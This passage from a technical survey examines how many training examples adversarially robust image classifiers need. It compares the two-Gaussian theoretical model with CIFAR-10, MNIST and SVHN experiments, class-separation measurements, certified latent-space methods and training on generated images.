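One training example is far too few for accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Carmon and colleagues' version of the model, which starts from n₀ examples, fits better. It predicts a gap only when the factor ε²√(d/n₀) is large.

At the fitted noise levels, n₀ = σ⁴/d is about 2,500 for σ = 52 and 7,600 for σ = 70. For comparison, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The table uses round values of n₀, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.5, the upper end of the range that Carmon and colleagues consider.

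| n₀ | Factor ε²√(d/n₀) | Lower bound on examples for robustness | Value that d must greatly exceed for a clear gap (n₀/ε⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 7 | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 15 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 22 | 160,000 |

A factor below 1 means that the formula is outside the range where it predicts a gap, not that robustness needs fewer examples than accuracy. The lower bound is also uninformative here, because for n₀ = 5,000 it only rules out robust learning from 15 or fewer examples, and ordinary learning already needs thousands.

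With n₀ = 5,000, σ is 62.6. For a flat mean and ε = 0.5, the exact error formulas give a lowest standard error of 18.8% and a lowest robust error of 32.9%. The sample-mean classifier needs about 7,200 examples to come within five percentage points of the lowest standard error and about 5,600 to come within five points of the lowest robust error. A pair of CIFAR-10 classes has 10,000 training images, enough for both. The model therefore predicts that CIFAR-10 classifiers will be less accurate under attack however many images they learn from, and that they will need about as many images to approach the best robust error as to approach the best standard error.

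The estimate of n₀ is probably too high. With equal noise in all directions and n₀ between 2,500 and 7,600, the sample-mean classifier would misclassify 29% to 37% of unperturbed images after training on 1,000 examples. The support vector machine of Fawzi and colleagues misclassified 21.3% after training on the same number. Real images seem easier to learn from than data from the fitted model, as expected if much of the noise lies in a few directions. But n₀ would have to be much lower to change the prediction. At ε = 0.5, the factor exceeds 1 only when n₀ is below d/16, or 192 examples.

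The gap widens only a little with more pixels. For an ImageNet crop with n₀ = 5,000 and the same ε, the factor is 1.4. A factor of 10 at that n₀ would require an image with 8 million values, about as many as in a 1,630 × 1,630 pixel colour photograph.

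## Whether image data behave like the model

### The experiments of 2018

Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training. At each step they used an attack to alter the training images within the budget, then adjusted the network's weights to label the altered images correctly. The trained network labelled almost all of the training images correctly under attack. On test images its standard accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy (100% minus the robust error) was only 47%, the best published figure at the time. (The paper's text mistakenly calls the 87% an error.) On MNIST the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of about 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

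They then varied the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. Each subset contained all the smaller ones and had equal numbers of images from every class. On each subset they trained networks against attacks of several sizes, then tested every network against attacks of several sizes. They plotted the best accuracy any network reached for each subset and test attack size. The best standard accuracy usually came from networks trained without attacks, and the best robust accuracy from those trained against the largest attacks, so the standard and robust curves usually describe different networks.

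On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still rising.

The SVHN result is more informative than those on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because comparing how many examples standard and robust classification need to reach the same error can mislead. In the two-Gaussian model with n₀ = 10,000, reaching an error of one third took about 14 times as many examples under attack, although both errors approached their lowest possible values at about the same rate. A higher minimum for robust error could produce the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That explanation is less likely on SVHN, where more images still improved robustness after they had stopped improving standard accuracy.

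None of these curves tests the √d scaling, because no experiment varied d while holding the signal, noise and budget per coordinate fixed. An MNIST image has 784 values and an image from the other two datasets has 3,072, but comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 changes the content of the images along with d. Enlarging photographs would not test the scaling either, since the new pixels nearly repeat their neighbours.

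In a further experiment, Schmidt and colleagues adapted the rounding step from the Bernoulli model to their MNIST network. They replaced the first layer with a fixed layer that computes how far each pixel value x exceeds ε and how far it exceeds 1 − ε, with negative amounts set to zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for every x up to ε and 1 − 2ε for every x from 1 − ε upwards. Later layers can therefore undo any attack on a fully black or white pixel.

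With this layer, the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference, as expected, since most pixels in photographs have intermediate values.

### Robust accuracy in late 2026

As of late 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, achieved by a network with 93.6% standard accuracy (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, describes another network that reaches 74% after training on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and a scaling law from the same work predicts that reaching a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰.

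The survey also cites Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every attack within the budget. The two-Gaussian model predicts much faster improvement. In the earlier example with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.5, going from 2 examples to 14, fewer than three doublings, raises the robust accuracy of the sample-mean classifier from 9% to 99%. Accuracy may rise more slowly on images because their useful features vary widely in strength, so each doubling lets a classifier learn only a few more of them.

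### Noise that pixels share

The model adds independent noise of equal size to every coordinate. The earlier figures for airplanes and automobiles show that photographs depart far from this. A single pixel had noise of about 7.8 signal units. If the two classes were Gaussian and the best linear rule had an error of 14.5%, the noise along the line between the class means would be at least 52 units, and the variance in that direction would be at least 44 times the average.

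Correlated noise changes the two sample sizes differently, at least for the sample-mean classifier. The L-infinity attack exploits the size of the error in each weight. That size depends on the noise in each pixel separately, so the number of examples needed for robustness stays of order ε²σ².

On unchanged inputs, what matters is the product of the errors in the weights with the noise in the new input. These products cancel less well if both follow the same patterns, such as an image being bright all over. Let r be the root-mean-square correlation between pixels, taken over all pairs and including each pixel paired with itself. If all pixels have the same variance, the sum of the products has a standard deviation of rσ²d/√n, and it stays below the signal d once n exceeds r²σ⁴. As long as this number is at least 1,

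robust examples / standard examples ≈ (ε / (σr))².

For independent pixels, r is 1/√d and the formula reduces to the earlier ratio ε²d/σ². The formula needs no conversion to signal units, since ε/σ is the budget divided by the standard deviation of a pixel. On CIFAR-10, ε/σ is 0.0314/0.251 = 0.125. Independent pixels would have r = 0.018, which gives a gap of about 48, and the gap closes when r reaches 0.125.

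That is a low threshold for photographs, because differences in overall brightness alone make distant pixels vary together. Past the threshold, shared noise makes ordinary classification so hard to learn that robustness adds little to the number of examples needed. The calculation assumes plain averaging, and a method that also estimates the covariance could give less weight to the noisiest patterns.

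Low intrinsic dimension is an extreme form of correlation. If the noise were spread equally over only k directions, r would be about 1/√k, so a gap at 8/255 would require k above 64.

### Many clouds in each class

A photograph class such as "faces" covers many poses and backgrounds, so one round Gaussian cloud describes it badly. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore fitted a mixture of many Gaussians to each class of a real image collection and sampled artificial images from these mixtures. Since they knew the density of each class, they could calculate the most accurate classifier exactly.

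The models for pairs of classes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, use one cloud for every thousand images. The MNIST models use 25 per class. Each cloud varies strongly in only a few directions, 10 for faces and 6 for digits, with weak noise in the rest. These numbers are modelling choices, not measurements of the dimension of real images. But samples from the models look like slightly blurred photographs, and the best classifier labels nearly all of them correctly.

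With clouds like these, the robustness of the most accurate classifier depends on their shapes. Richardson and Weiss prove that if all the clouds have the same strong variation and the same very small weak noise, this classifier's output for almost every input stays the same under any change shorter than half the smallest distance between the surfaces on which the two classes lie.

If one class is much narrower than the other in some direction, the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose both classes are centred at 0 along one direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The narrow class is more probable only within about 0.03 of the centre, so a change of 0.03 is enough to make the classifier misclassify a typical member of that class. For male and female faces, fooling the best classifier took an average L2 change of 3.3 with matched noise, and 0.9 after Richardson and Weiss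 added one broad cloud to each class.

No amount of data removes this kind of fragility from the most accurate classifier, because the fragility comes from the distribution. The two-Gaussian model excludes it by giving both classes the same covariance.

Richardson and Weiss also trained several kinds of classifier on the data with matched noise, where a robust and accurate rule exists. Convolutional networks, trained without attacks, were accurate but fragile on all 15 data sets. The table gives the results for smiling and unsmiling faces.

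| Classifier | Average L2 change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 3.14 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |

Raising the number of training images to one million made no significant difference to the network. The machine with a radial kernel, which classifies a new image by its distances from training images, learned a fairly robust rule from the same data. The data therefore contained enough information for such a rule, but training the network did not produce one. This shows that a shortage of examples is not the only reason networks are fragile. It is consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which limits what even the best method can achieve with few examples.

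The results were similar on real photographs, for five CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. On CIFAR-10, though, the radial machine was more robust, but its standard accuracy was on average 7% below the network's.

### Knowledge of images

A mean drawn from N(0, I), as in the lower bound, looks like television static, whereas the mean image of a real class is mostly smooth. A learning algorithm that uses this smoothness can succeed with fewer examples.

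In the earlier case with d = 3,072, σ = 4.83 and ε = 0.5, the sample-mean classifier needs 14 examples for a robust error of 1%. If the mean is constant within every 4 × 4 block of pixels in each colour channel, a learner that knows this can average the weights within each block, which divides their noise by four. One example then gives as accurate an estimate as 16 did before, and typically a robust error of about 0.4%. The gap disappears even though the noise in the data and the attack are unchanged.

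Convolutional layers build in a different kind of knowledge, that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image. The MNIST experiment is a clearer test of how much such knowledge can reduce the number of images needed, because the original network could have learned the thresholding filters itself. Fixing the filters in advance reduced both that number and what the network could represent.

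On CIFAR-10, image generators may provide useful knowledge. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal representations of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as an extra training signal. Adding this signal to a leading method that already trained on generated images raised both standard and robust accuracy.

### Whether the classes overlap

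If an adversary with a budget of 8/255 could turn many pictures of cats and horses into the same image, no training set would be large enough for robust classification. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* tests for this by applying its exact formula to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal took 2,000 training images from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 of each dataset. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

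Bhagoji and colleagues then paired as many images as possible with images from the other class within a distance of twice the budget. As in the earlier example with six inputs, the lowest possible robust error is half the fraction of images that were paired.

Under an L-infinity budget, this minimum is zero for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the budget reaches 0.5, when the adversary can turn every image a uniform grey. For cats and horses it is zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times 8/255.

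Under an L2 budget, the CIFAR-10 classes were again well separated, since raising the error to 1/2 took a much larger budget than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Yet adversarial training broke down at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Overlap between the sampled images therefore can't explain why CIFAR-10 was the hardest.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured L-infinity distances between images across whole datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

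| Collection | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances exceed twice the budget. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds after removing a handful of images that are very noisy or are duplicates with different labels.

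Yang and colleagues prove that if two classes are at least 2r apart, the rule that picks the class with the nearest possible member withstands every change smaller than r. They conclude that current training methods are at fault, not the data. In their experiments, networks trained with each of three robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for the two methods they combined it with.

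They also caution that their distances describe finite samples, not the distributions behind them. In the two-Gaussian model with d = 10,000, coordinates of ±1 in the mean, σ = 100 and ε = 0.5, no classifier has a robust error below 30.9%. But in a sample of 2,000 inputs per class, even the closest two inputs with different labels differ by about 450 in some coordinate, and the adversary can close a difference of only 1. The classes would therefore seem very far apart, and the transport formula would give a minimum error of zero.

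Separated samples therefore do not show that robust error on new images is low or that the sample complexity is small. Schmidt and colleagues point out that people usually still recognise the altered images, which is better evidence that the classes hardly overlap. If so, a good robust rule exists for photographs, as it does in the two-Gaussian model at noise of order d^(1/4), and the difficulty is in learning it.

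### Gaussian clouds inside pretrained networks

Images may form Gaussian clouds after a network has processed them, even if their raw pixels do not. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers called its latent representation. They keep the encoder fixed and add a few layers, the last of which outputs 128 numbers.

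The clouds result partly from this step. For CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues train the added layers to separate the classes and make each cloud equally wide in all directions. For ImageNet, they also penalise departures from a Gaussian shape.

The paper checks the fit with Mardia's test, which compares the asymmetry and tails of a sample with those of a Gaussian. Every class in both collections passes, which means only that the test detected no clear departure from a Gaussian. The average scores are 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet, but the paper doesn't define the scale. If these were p-values, they would normally count as failures.

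The classifier picks the cloud that best fits a latent point, allowing for each cloud's shape and how common its class is. For each image, it also gives a radius within which no L2 change should alter the answer. On CIFAR-10 its standard accuracy is 90.1%, and its certified accuracy is 84.5% at a radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. On ImageNet its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is 45.7%. The best method in the paper's comparison reaches 67.0%, but it uses a diffusion model and takes about 13 times as long per image.

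These radii are distances between images. A short change to an image can move the latent point the encoder gives it by up to L times the length of the change, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues divide a safe distance in latent space by L to get a safe distance in pixels. L varies from image to image, and they estimate it statistically, so the certificate fails if the estimate is too low.

An L-infinity budget is even harder to convert, because the encoder does not map the cube of allowed pixel changes to a cube in latent space. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an L2 length of 1.74, well above the largest radius in their results.

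They also prove a bound for clouds that are only roughly Gaussian. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent points and the fitted mixture, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, is at most κ. Then the certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a loss of 100, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Mardia's test does not measure this divergence. The proof also counts every point whose predicted label cannot change, even if that label is wrong.

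The theorem's bound on the number of examples has a misprint. The proof shows that with n examples in d dimensions, the error in the learned radius is at most of order (d/n)^(1/4), up to logarithms. On the order of d/t⁴ examples is therefore enough to bring the error below a level t, not (d/t)^(1/4) as the theorem states. Going from 3,072 pixel values to 128 latent numbers divides this number by 24. However, this saving in the last step depends on the examples used earlier to train the encoder, which had already learned from many other images and been fine-tuned against attacks.

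### The caveats of Schmidt and colleagues

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the lower bound might not apply to real images if the noise is much smaller than in the model, or if a learner has prior knowledge of the means that occur in them.

CIFAR-10 gives little support to the low-noise explanation, because the noise in a single pixel is close to d^(1/4). The data differ more from the model in that noise is correlated across pixels, which the paper's discussion does not consider. Prior knowledge is a better-supported explanation, since results with the thresholding layer on a real dataset show that such knowledge can replace many examples.

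They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Later work with generated images partly supports this. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer against attacks of 8/255 and varied the share of training images drawn from a pool of 50 million generated ones.

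| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The first row may understate the accuracy achievable with CIFAR-10 alone, because Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes without stopping early when the network began to overfit. More images still clearly helped, raising standard accuracy by as much as robust accuracy.

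In the two-Gaussian model, generated examples cannot help the best method, because a generator that learns from the training set is part of the learning method, and the lower bound covers every method. If the CIFAR-10 generator learned only from the 50,000 training images, those images and the knowledge built into the generator were enough for a robust accuracy of about 74%. In that case, the 2018 network reached only 47% largely because of how it learned. The Gaussian model has no comparable gap, since simple averaging comes within a logarithmic factor of the best method.
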